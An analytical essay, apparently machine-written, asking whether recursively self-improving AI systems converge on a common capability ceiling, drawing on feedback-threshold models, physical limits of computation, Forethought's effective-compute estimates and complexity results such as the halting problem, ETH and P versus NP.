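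- Explosion (k far above 1). An AI can reinvest its gains in more hardware, faster processing and better algorithms, which humans could never do with their own brains, so it grows much faster than they did.

In this metaphor, growth has a final level only if it fizzles, which happens when each improvement leads to a smaller one. If an improvement of size 1 leads to another of size k, then k², and so on, the total is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and doubling the initial improvement doubles it. Chains that fizzle therefore end at different levels if their returns or initial improvements differ. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the metaphor doesn't show where growth would end.

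Yudkowsky's argument for the fizzle includes a formula in which the starting point matters less. If an AI invests an amount of work w, it gets a return of log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), and the sequence settles almost at once. With natural logarithms, the return settles at about 4.65 when w is 100 and about 13.8 when w is a million, so a start 10,000 times as large leads to a final return only about three times as large. The final levels still differ, but a forecaster who needed only a rough answer might ignore the difference.

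Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the threshold measurable. They ask by what percentage the rate of algorithmic progress rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, counting every feedback loop between the two. If that percentage is above 1, growth speeds up even without more human labour or computing hardware. They describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out", but it need not stop. If the percentage is constant, it equals Ord's r, and the power law then has no ceiling.

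In September 2026, researchers made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general AI capability. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, but they think it has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon reach 15 percent.

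Even if it passes 15 percent, the acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures whose computing costs add up, and that AI can improve only one of them. They write the overall efficiency A as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ is the efficiency of the procedure that AI cannot improve and A₂ that of the other. If A₁ is 100, then A is 50 when A₂ is 100, and 90 when A₂ is 900. However large A₂ becomes, A stays below 100. A second chain with an A₁ of 200 could get close to 200. Both could pass through a period of self-sustaining acceleration and still end at levels set by a part of the process that neither had improved. The spurt would resume if AI learned to improve that part too.

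Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes a ceiling from the start. His threshold is

R = χa/σ

where a is how much an increase in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and use in the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later development cycles. As capability approaches a limit X, σ goes to infinity and R falls to zero, so any acceleration eventually ends.

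Burtsev simulated chains with the same start and the same X, but with different strengths of feedback from AI to research. On his scale X is 1, human-like general AI is at 0.5 and superintelligence is at 0.8. Getting from 0.5 to 0.8 takes 72 years without feedback, about 53 years with the weakest feedback, for which R never exceeds 1, and less than six months with the strongest. He chose the settings for illustration, so these times are not forecasts. All the chains approach the same limit, including the one with the weakest feedback, because ordinary research continues to raise its capability.

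The chains converge because Burtsev gave them the same limit, X. He states that X belongs to a research paradigm and that a new architecture or scientific insight could raise it. Two chains in different paradigms would therefore approach different limits unless one of them reached the other's paradigm.

Burtsev also allows for developers learning from one another. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they get 1.2 units of further improvement from each unit. This exchange could also keep two chains close together in capability. If they rose together because each was copying the other's discoveries, an observer might wrongly conclude that they were approaching a natural limit.

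### Ceilings common to all chains and ceilings particular to one

Ord's own list of ceilings runs from limits that apply to any possible mind down to limits that a chain inherits from its first system. They differ in how many chains share them:

| Ceiling | Why growth might stop there | Which chains share it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to gain knowledge, can lose an unbalanced game, and cannot predict some chaotic systems | All |
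| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it is slow | Those with the same resources |
| Hardware paradigm | Even the best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Those that cannot move to another kind of hardware |
| Algorithmic paradigm | Even the best neural network may use its computation poorly | Those that cannot move to another kind of algorithm |
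| Training data | Data on many subjects lacks context and knowledge that people do not put into words | Those that cannot get better data |
| Starting system | The first AI has a limitation that its successors never overcome | Possibly only one |

Only the limits of intelligence itself are necessarily the same for all chains. The limits per unit of resource follow from laws that are the same everywhere, but the level they permit depends on how much matter and energy a chain controls. Every current AI company could face the same paradigm and data limits even if some possible chains would not.

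Ord distinguishes these ceilings from limits on speed, such as a minimum time for designing and training a successor. A speed limit can turn accelerating growth into steady exponential growth but does not stop a chain.

A chain ends at the lowest ceiling that it cannot remove. Suppose that, on some scale, physics sets a ceiling of 1,000, silicon one of 300, neural networks one of 200 and the available data one of 120. If two chains cannot get past the data ceiling, both end at 120. If one of them also inherits a flaw that limits it to 70, it ends there, even though every other ceiling is the same for both. The convergence assumption therefore requires that every chain can remove all the ceilings below the shared one.

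Whether a chain can remove a ceiling may depend on the level it has already reached. If it takes a system at level 150 to invent a replacement for neural networks, a chain stuck at 120 for lack of data can't invent one. A chain that starts with slightly better data might reach 150, invent the replacement and continue to 300. A small difference in starting data would then lead to a large difference in final capability.

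The final level may also depend on which parts of AI development a chain can improve. Forethought very roughly estimates that improving software alone could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. The estimate rises to about 18 if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 23 if AI and robots also produce the chips using energy captured on Earth. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow after only about three orders of magnitude, with growth picking up again later through better chips and more of them. A chain without access to chip factories could stay at the level where the software explosion slowed.

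## Estimating the physical limits and asking who shares them

Physics limits every computer in at least four ways. Erasing information takes energy, changing from one state to another takes time, a region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, and no signal travels faster than light. These laws are the same for every chain, so they look like the best candidates for a common ceiling. But the limit each law sets also depends on a quantity that can differ between chains, such as a computer's energy or size.

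### Energy, speed, memory and distance

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why erasing a bit produces heat. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so the information in a bit can't disappear. If it leaves the computer's memory, it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

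According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026), one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, it is enough to erase 100 times as many. A refrigerator on Earth would use all the energy saved, so only a chain that can release its heat into space would benefit.

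The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. A step in a computation takes the machine from one state to another that is reliably distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least

t = h/4E

for such a change, where h is Planck's constant. In a long sequence of distinct states, each step takes at least twice as long, so the maximum rate is 2E/h, or about 3 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

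An older limit uses the spread of the system's energy instead of its average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two limits and proved that some states reach the combined limit or come arbitrarily close to it. A better proof that uses only the average and spread of the energy therefore couldn't lower this limit.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. Lloyd notes that critics said such limits rested on a misreading of the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Margolus and Levitin's proof avoids this problem because it counts changes of state directly.

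Landauer's limit applies to the energy a computer gives off as heat, so it restricts what the computer can do with a given supply of power. Margolus and Levitin's limit applies to the energy the computer contains while it works, which it can reuse.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein's bound restricts memory. A region of radius R that contains total energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

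I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. Doubling either the radius or the energy doubles the maximum. Finally, a signal needs at least 2R/c to cross a computer of radius R. It takes light about 17 minutes to cross a region as wide as the Earth's orbit, so a computer of that size could do an enormous amount of work in parallel but would be slow at any calculation in which distant parts must wait for each other's results.

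### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Using all the energy in its mass, it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. He estimated that it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, but its contents would then resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at a temperature of more than 500 million kelvin.

Bekenstein's bound for a computer of this mass and size is about 10⁴² bits, which is 11 orders of magnitude more than Lloyd's estimate. It is a true upper bound, but the laptop would fall far short of it. According to Lloyd, matter reaches the bound only as a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits because it would be so small, and it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

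Errors would probably stop the laptop from reaching its maximum speed, because it would have to correct them and get rid of the resulting heat. Lloyd calculates that even if only one operation in 10 billion went wrong, the laptop would have to give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much power as the sun emits. He concludes that it would need to run more slowly.

He also considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, so the two estimates of the limit for a single kilogram differ by more than 10 orders of magnitude. Which estimate applies to a chain depends on how well it can control matter at extreme energies. The computer would also have to read the data it stores, and reading 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years.

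### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced it, so information is lost. A NOT gate loses nothing, because you can always work out its input from its output.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps, which lose no information, are enough for any computation. Lloyd illustrates this with the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. The gate can draw energy from a battery and return it afterwards, so in principle the computation need not release any heat.

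But a reversible computer accumulates information it doesn't need. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, point out that clearing this information for the next computation takes energy. The computer can avoid much of this energy use by copying the answer and then running the computation backwards, but this requires more time and memory. Correcting errors also takes energy, because it means erasing bits.

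Takahashi and Hayashi construct a case in which an agent learns n bits about its environment while releasing almost no heat. It starts with n blank bits of memory and copies the information into them reversibly. But blank memory is a resource, and if the agent has to make it by erasing used memory, it releases at least as much heat as Landauer's limit requires.

Reversible computing therefore raises a ceiling only for chains that develop it. If one chain keeps using conventional chips while another builds reliable reversible ones, Landauer's limit could stop the first chain well before the second. Even two chains with reversible chips could differ in how much blank memory they have.

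### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns these limits into an estimate of how far effective compute could rise. For chips, the calculation is short:

1. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule.
2. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it loses about 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, which makes about 10.
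3. The limit is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Chips in March 2025 managed about 10¹³, which leaves room for a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Only about two of these orders of magnitude are available with current chip technology. The rest would require a different kind of hardware.

Forethought starts its estimate for chip production from AI's share of the world's electricity, which it put at 0.1 to 0.3 percent. That share might rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

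With about 12 orders of magnitude for software, and the figure for chips rounded down to 6, these add up to the totals below. Forethought also describes who would control each part:

| What the chain can improve | Orders of magnitude | Who controls what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | Also the chip supply chain, including firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
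| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | 23 | Also mining, construction and energy, with a larger role for China and the Gulf states |
| All of these, with all the sun's energy | 32 | Also whoever can build on that scale in space |

The chip and energy figures have probably changed since March 2025, but not by much on this scale. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar improves about 1.5-fold per year. If computation per joule has improved at the same rate, chips in December 2026 perform about 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which is 6.2 orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit. At that rate they would need another 35 years to reach it.

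The best guide to AI's energy use is spending on computing hardware, which Genewein and colleagues say has grown roughly 2.5-fold per year over the last decade. If AI's electricity use has grown as fast, it has risen about fivefold since March 2025, which would use up about 0.7 of the 5 orders of magnitude for production on Earth.

### Why the software figure is the weakest

Physics determines very little of the software figure. Forethought estimates that a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning. It assumes that a future GPT-6 will need 10²⁹ operations of training and that each will be as useful as one in the brain, so the AI's training would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but this doesn't affect the calculation, which depends on the assumed number of operations.

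Human learning isn't the limit either, so Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The range of 4 to 10 comes from Davidson and Houlden's work in Forethought's *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which multiplies guesses about seven improvements on human learning:

| Improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
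| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and worried that they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. They note that the resulting gains would be much bigger than any on record. The training efficiency of GPT-2-level models, for example, rose by 2 orders of magnitude in three years.

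In the LessWrong discussion of *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic asked why better learning algorithms should give a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the number. An author agreed that this item was "especially ungrounded". It stood for all the improvements the list had missed, and the method had been to ask interviewees to guess. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than the published range, but said the other items contained some evidence. A reader can check, for instance, the claim that a human lifetime contains insufficient data.

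I would not be surprised if this figure were off by several orders of magnitude in either direction, and every total in Forethought's estimate includes it.

### Equal limits need equal resources

Suppose two chains have reached Landauer's limit with identical chips that perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. One has a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the other has a terawatt. The first can perform 3 × 10²⁸ operations per second and the second 3 × 10³¹. Neither can improve its chips further, but a calculation that takes the second chain a day takes the first about 2.7 years.

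How much the extra power adds to capability depends on the task. It would add nothing in Hutter's world of tic-tac-toe, but Forethought estimates that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Nobody knows whether that relationship would still hold near the physical limits. If it did, the two chains would stay about one such improvement apart for as long as their power supplies differed.

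The same reasoning applies at any scale. Ord points out that the solar system has one star and the galaxy about 200 billion, so a chain that controlled the whole galaxy would have about 11 orders of magnitude more energy than one confined to the solar system. If the extra energy made it more intelligent, its physical ceiling would be far higher. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same laws he used for his laptop to all the matter in the universe, and the totals differ because the amounts of matter, energy and time do.

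A sufficiently capable chain with no rivals and unlimited time would plausibly get more energy, so a difference in resources would be temporary, which supports the convergence assumption. But two chains in the same solar system share one sun, and if one captures 99.9 percent of the sun's output, the other can have at most 0.1 percent. Leaving for other stars is slow. Ord notes that the resources within reach grow only with the cube of time, because a chain that expands in all directions at a steady speed covers a sphere. A chain that levels off early may also never become capable enough to leave.

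Even with the same resources as the others, a chain of self-improving systems could stop improving long before it found the best of the finite number of programs that fit on its hardware.

### Energy bounds on intelligence itself

Some researchers have tried to relate energy to intelligence directly, rather than through operations per second. If they could show that each joule yields at most a fixed amount of intelligence, chains with equal power would at least have the same upper bound.

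Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, measures intelligence I as a weighted score on a finite set of tasks. He assumes that I is at most α times the number of irreversible operations, where α is the amount of useful intelligence that each operation yields. With Landauer's limit, this gives

E ≥ F × kT ln 2 × I/α

where E is the energy used and F is the factor by which the hardware exceeds the theoretical minimum. The formula doesn't give all chains the same bound, because α depends on the algorithm. If one chain's algorithm gets 1,000 times as much out of each operation as another's, its minimum energy for the same score is 1,000 times lower.

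The assumption is also open to doubt. Perrier argues that planning involves irreversible operations, namely merging possible futures and overwriting memories. But Bennett's result means a computer can plan with reversible steps if it has enough memory. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far his approach generalises.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a stronger reason to doubt that heat limits intelligence. They analyse Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For one way of building a universal machine, the heat from running a program is, up to a constant,

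Q = kT ln 2 × (length of the program − K)

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output. If a 1,000-bit program produces an output that a 100-bit program could also produce, the machine pays for the 900 extra bits. If it runs the shortest program, the heat stays below a fixed constant, however complex the output is. So there is no minimum heat that rises with the sophistication of the answer. The catch is that no general procedure can find the shortest program, and the result leaves out the cost of looking for it.

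Knowledge may therefore be scarcer than energy. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) models a solver that searches through possible programs, so each bit of missing knowledge about a class of tasks doubles the work. In this model, a system that already contains m bits of information about the class can be at most about 2ᵐ times faster, apart from a constant factor. That maximum is about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. By Landauer's principle, storing those 40 bits takes a minimum of only about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so a lack of energy would hardly ever prevent a chain from having them.

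A chain could still acquire the missing information later, but it would need a source. Takahashi and Hayashi use a standard theorem of information theory to show that an agent cannot learn more about its environment from a set of observations than those observations contain. Two chains with the same chips and power could therefore remain at different levels if one had better data at the start and the other had no way to collect similar data.

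## Asking which tasks have a ceiling that no intelligence can pass

Physical limits restrict how much a chain can compute, but extra computation helps far more with some tasks than with others. Tasks fall roughly into four kinds, which have different implications for the convergence assumption:

| Kind of task | Example | What limits performance | What follows for chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Checkers | Perfect play, which programs have reached | All good chains can share a final level |
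| Undecidable | Telling whether any given program will ever stop | No program can handle every case | All chains fall short, possibly by different amounts |
| Believed hard | Finding the shortest route through many cities | The known methods take exponential time | Better hardware separates chains very little, but better methods can separate them a lot |
| Short of information | Forecasting the weather weeks ahead | The available data | Chains with the same data share an upper bound |

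Many real jobs combine several kinds of task. Designing a drug, for example, involves a difficult search through possible molecules and predicting how the human body will respond from incomplete data.

### Solved games

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the team had worked on it since 1989. Programs that follow the team's solution never lose, so all chains that can learn the solution end at the same level, as in Hutter's world of tic-tac-toe.

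Even here, whether two systems end at the same level depends on how capability is measured. Two programs that never lose may win different numbers of games against people, because one may be better at reaching positions where people make mistakes.

### Undecidable problems

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. The proof has three steps:

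1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Use H to write a program D that reads the code of any program and checks whether that program would stop if it were given its own code. D then does the opposite: it runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever".
3. Run D on its own code. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs forever, and if H's answer is that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

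The proof applies to every program, including any AI that runs on a computer, so no chain can get around it by becoming more intelligent. Two chains could still stop improving at different points, because there is no best halting checker among those that make no mistakes. Each one must leave some cases unanswered, and adding the right answer to one of those cases produces a better checker.

People have made progress on particular cases. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the halting problem for all Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape. The machines that eventually stop all do so within 47,176,870 steps. A chain could go on to machines with six states, then seven, and would never run out of harder cases.

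### Tasks that seem to take exponential time

For many practical problems, such as planning routes, a good answer is easy to check but seems hard to find. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to decide whether a round trip through n cities can be shorter than a given length. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem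 in NP.

The best general algorithms for the travelling salesman problem take roughly 2ⁿ steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Suppose one chain can afford 10¹⁸ steps and another can afford a million times as many. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the second chain can handle only 20 more cities. The table compares this with two cheaper methods:

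| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²⁴ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 79 |
| 2^(n/2) | 119 | 159 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

With a 2ⁿ method, even 11 orders of magnitude more energy, drawn from the galaxy, would add only about 37 cities, so chains with very different resources end close together on this task.

Chains of self-improving systems that start differently end at the same level on such tasks only if they use equally good methods. In the Subset Sum problem, the task is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, but the best known method takes roughly 2^(n/2). Halving the exponent raises the largest solvable n from 59 to 119 on the same hardware, and a chain that kept the old method would need about 10¹⁸ times as much hardware to match that. If one chain found an n³ method for an NP-complete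 problem and another did not, the first could solve far larger instances.

### What was known in late 2026

P versus NP was still unsolved on 3 December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (25 November 2026) that for the first time he felt a proof of this was "not far".

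Knowing whether P = NP would not be enough for a forecaster to tell whether NP-complete problems have a practical ceiling. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time methods for these problems, but not methods that take n^(log n) steps, a number that grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. A proof that P = NP might not provide a useful method, as Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out. For example, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but it needs about 10³⁰ steps even when n is 2.

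Arguments that hard tasks limit every intelligence therefore often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0.

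The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms, found by their AI models, that solve 3-SAT in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O(...) hides a constant factor. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c. Genewein and colleagues call these results candidate refutations, but OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later.

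The refutation hardly changes the guaranteed running time for inputs of realistic size. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculated when that time falls below 2ⁿ, the number of steps needed to try every setting of n switches. If the hidden constant is 2, this happens at about 10³² switches, and if it is 3, at about 10¹²⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of rules per switch. For these formulas, the proof guarantees no gain until the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. A program might run faster than its guarantee, but the proof doesn't imply that it would at any size people could use.

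The new algorithms don't help with the travelling salesman problem or Subset Sum either, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the algorithms lose their speed advantage.

Many of the results that rested on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. This rules out 2^(n^0.9), for example, but allows the new algorithms. The hypothesis remains plausible, but ETH also seemed plausible until October. The main evidence for ETH was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, and *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) cites ETH's history to illustrate how limited such evidence is. The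 case for P ≠ NP is somewhat better. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) argues that a more persuasive reason to believe it is that one fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP easy.

Proven hardness results are much weaker than these hypotheses. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a new proof that checking whether a list of n items contains a duplicate takes at least n(log n)ᵃ logic gates, for some positive constant a. The best earlier minimums for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to n.

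Mathematicians can prove more when they restrict the operations a computer may use. In November Anthropic's AI proved that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns the permanent, a large sum of products of the numbers in an n × n table. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) of them, where Ω allows for a constant factor. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. The proof leaves P versus NP open, because a program can look for one short route without computing an expression that covers all routes.

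For most practical tasks, then, a forecaster can say that the known methods are slow, but not that every possible method is. Even the hardness of the problems that encryption relies on is in doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography.

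### What a worst-case bound leaves open

Even if someone proved that every algorithm for the travelling salesman problem takes 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, chains could still differ greatly in how well they plan routes. The proof would apply only to finding the shortest route in the hardest cases.

Eurasia Review describes a map of 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible round trips has almost 99,000 digits, and 2ⁿ for n = 24,978 is about 10⁷⁵¹⁹. Yet on 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units with a heuristic, a method that often works well but guarantees nothing. By June researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01 percent of the shortest possible. In May 2004 they proved that it was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor, a tiny fraction of the time the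 worst-case figure suggests.

For most purposes, a route within 0.01 percent of the shortest is as good as the shortest. Two chains that both get that close have almost the same capability on this task, even if neither can solve every case exactly. But a chain with poor heuristics might stay 10 percent above the shortest route, and the worst-case bound would not show the difference.

Typical cases can also be easier than the worst ones. Whether a random 3-SAT puzzle has a solution depends largely on whether it has more or fewer than about 4.26 rules per switch. *On Super Strong ETH* notes that polynomial-time algorithms exist for finding solutions to random puzzles below such thresholds. It also proves that random puzzles are easier than one strong hypothesis about the worst case would imply.

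Experience with similar problems can help too. *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (Belova, Dementiev and Sagunov, 2026) combines exact algorithms for NP-hard problems with machine learning predictions about the solution. If a prediction is good, the algorithm has less to search. A chain that had planned a billion delivery routes might therefore beat one with the same hardware and algorithm but no such experience. On hard tasks, the starting system's training data could matter more than a large difference in computing power.

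### Tasks limited by missing information

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.001 degrees, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches 1 degree. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, the forecast is useful for about ten days. A more intelligent system with the same measurements can't forecast further ahead, because many different states of the atmosphere fit those measurements and lead to different weather.

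Instruments a million times as precise would add another 20 days, so large differences in data lead to small differences in performance, just as large differences in hardware do at 2ⁿ steps. Better instruments may help even less in the real atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If he was right, each improvement in the measurements adds less time than the one before, and the total approaches a limit of a few weeks for all chains that forecast weather, however good their instruments are.

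In other tasks, a small difference in information can change the ceiling a lot. Suppose that 30 percent of patients with identical medical records have a certain disease. A system that sees only the records cannot tell these patients apart, so its best option is to predict that none of them has the disease, which is right 70 percent of the time. All chains that see only the records share this limit, but a chain that can also order a decisive blood test can be right every time.

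### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some solvable problems have no fastest program. His speedup theorem states that for any computable amount of speedup, there is a yes-or-no problem such that for every program that solves it, another program solves it faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs.

With an exponential speedup, if the first program needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for some large input, the second needs at most 1,000 and a third needs at most about 10. This can't continue forever for a single input, because every program takes at least one step. There is no contradiction, because each new program may have a longer, though still finite, list of exceptions on which it is no faster.

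On such a problem, a faster program always exists, so if the measure covers all inputs, there is no top level at which chains could meet. But a chain may have no way to find a faster program. Blum showed in 1971 that no general procedure can turn every program for a given problem into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs.

Blum constructed his problems to prove the theorem, and there is no reason to think routing or drug design works the same way. Matrix multiplication, which is central to modern AI, has a milder version of the same property. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for two n × n matrices, and Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd later proved that for any algorithm of Strassen's type, there is another with a smaller exponent. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved in November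 2026 that the limit of these exponents is exactly 9/4.

The exponent can therefore keep falling forever, but the total gain is limited. Suppose one chain has reached an exponent of 2.3 and another is almost at 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, the second chain's algorithm is about twice as fast if the hidden constants are equal. Yampolskiy warns that such constants can change which algorithm is faster in practice, so the chain with the larger exponent might be ahead.

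### The best program that fits on a machine

No real computer can handle infinitely many inputs, which suggests a simple argument for a common ceiling. A computer with M bits of memory can hold at most 2ᴹ different programs. Because that number is finite, any fixed test has a highest score that this computer can reach, and at least one program reaches it.

The argument is valid, and the highest score on the list belongs to a program that the computer can run, whereas no known design comes close to the speed of Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which runs at the physical limits. The highest score is the same for all chains with identical hardware, but may differ if the hardware does.

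But the argument shows only that the best program exists, not that a chain will find it. One kilobyte of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different programs. If the ultimate laptop could test one program with each of its 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, checking them all would take about 10²⁴¹⁵ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Modern AI models take up many gigabytes, so checking every program of that size would take far longer.

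Testing a single program can be just as slow. The halting problem is solvable in principle for programs on a computer with M bits of memory, because the computer has only 2ᴹ possible states. A program still running after 2ᴹ steps must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. For one kilobyte of memory, though, 2ᴹ is also about 10²⁴⁶⁶.

Yampolskiy describes a search through all programs up to a certain size. The best-known version is Levin search. This method is guaranteed to find a better program if one exists, but he considers it infeasible in practice. A real chain of self-improving systems can test only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, and the current system chooses which ones. Two chains with identical computers may therefore test different designs and end with different programs.

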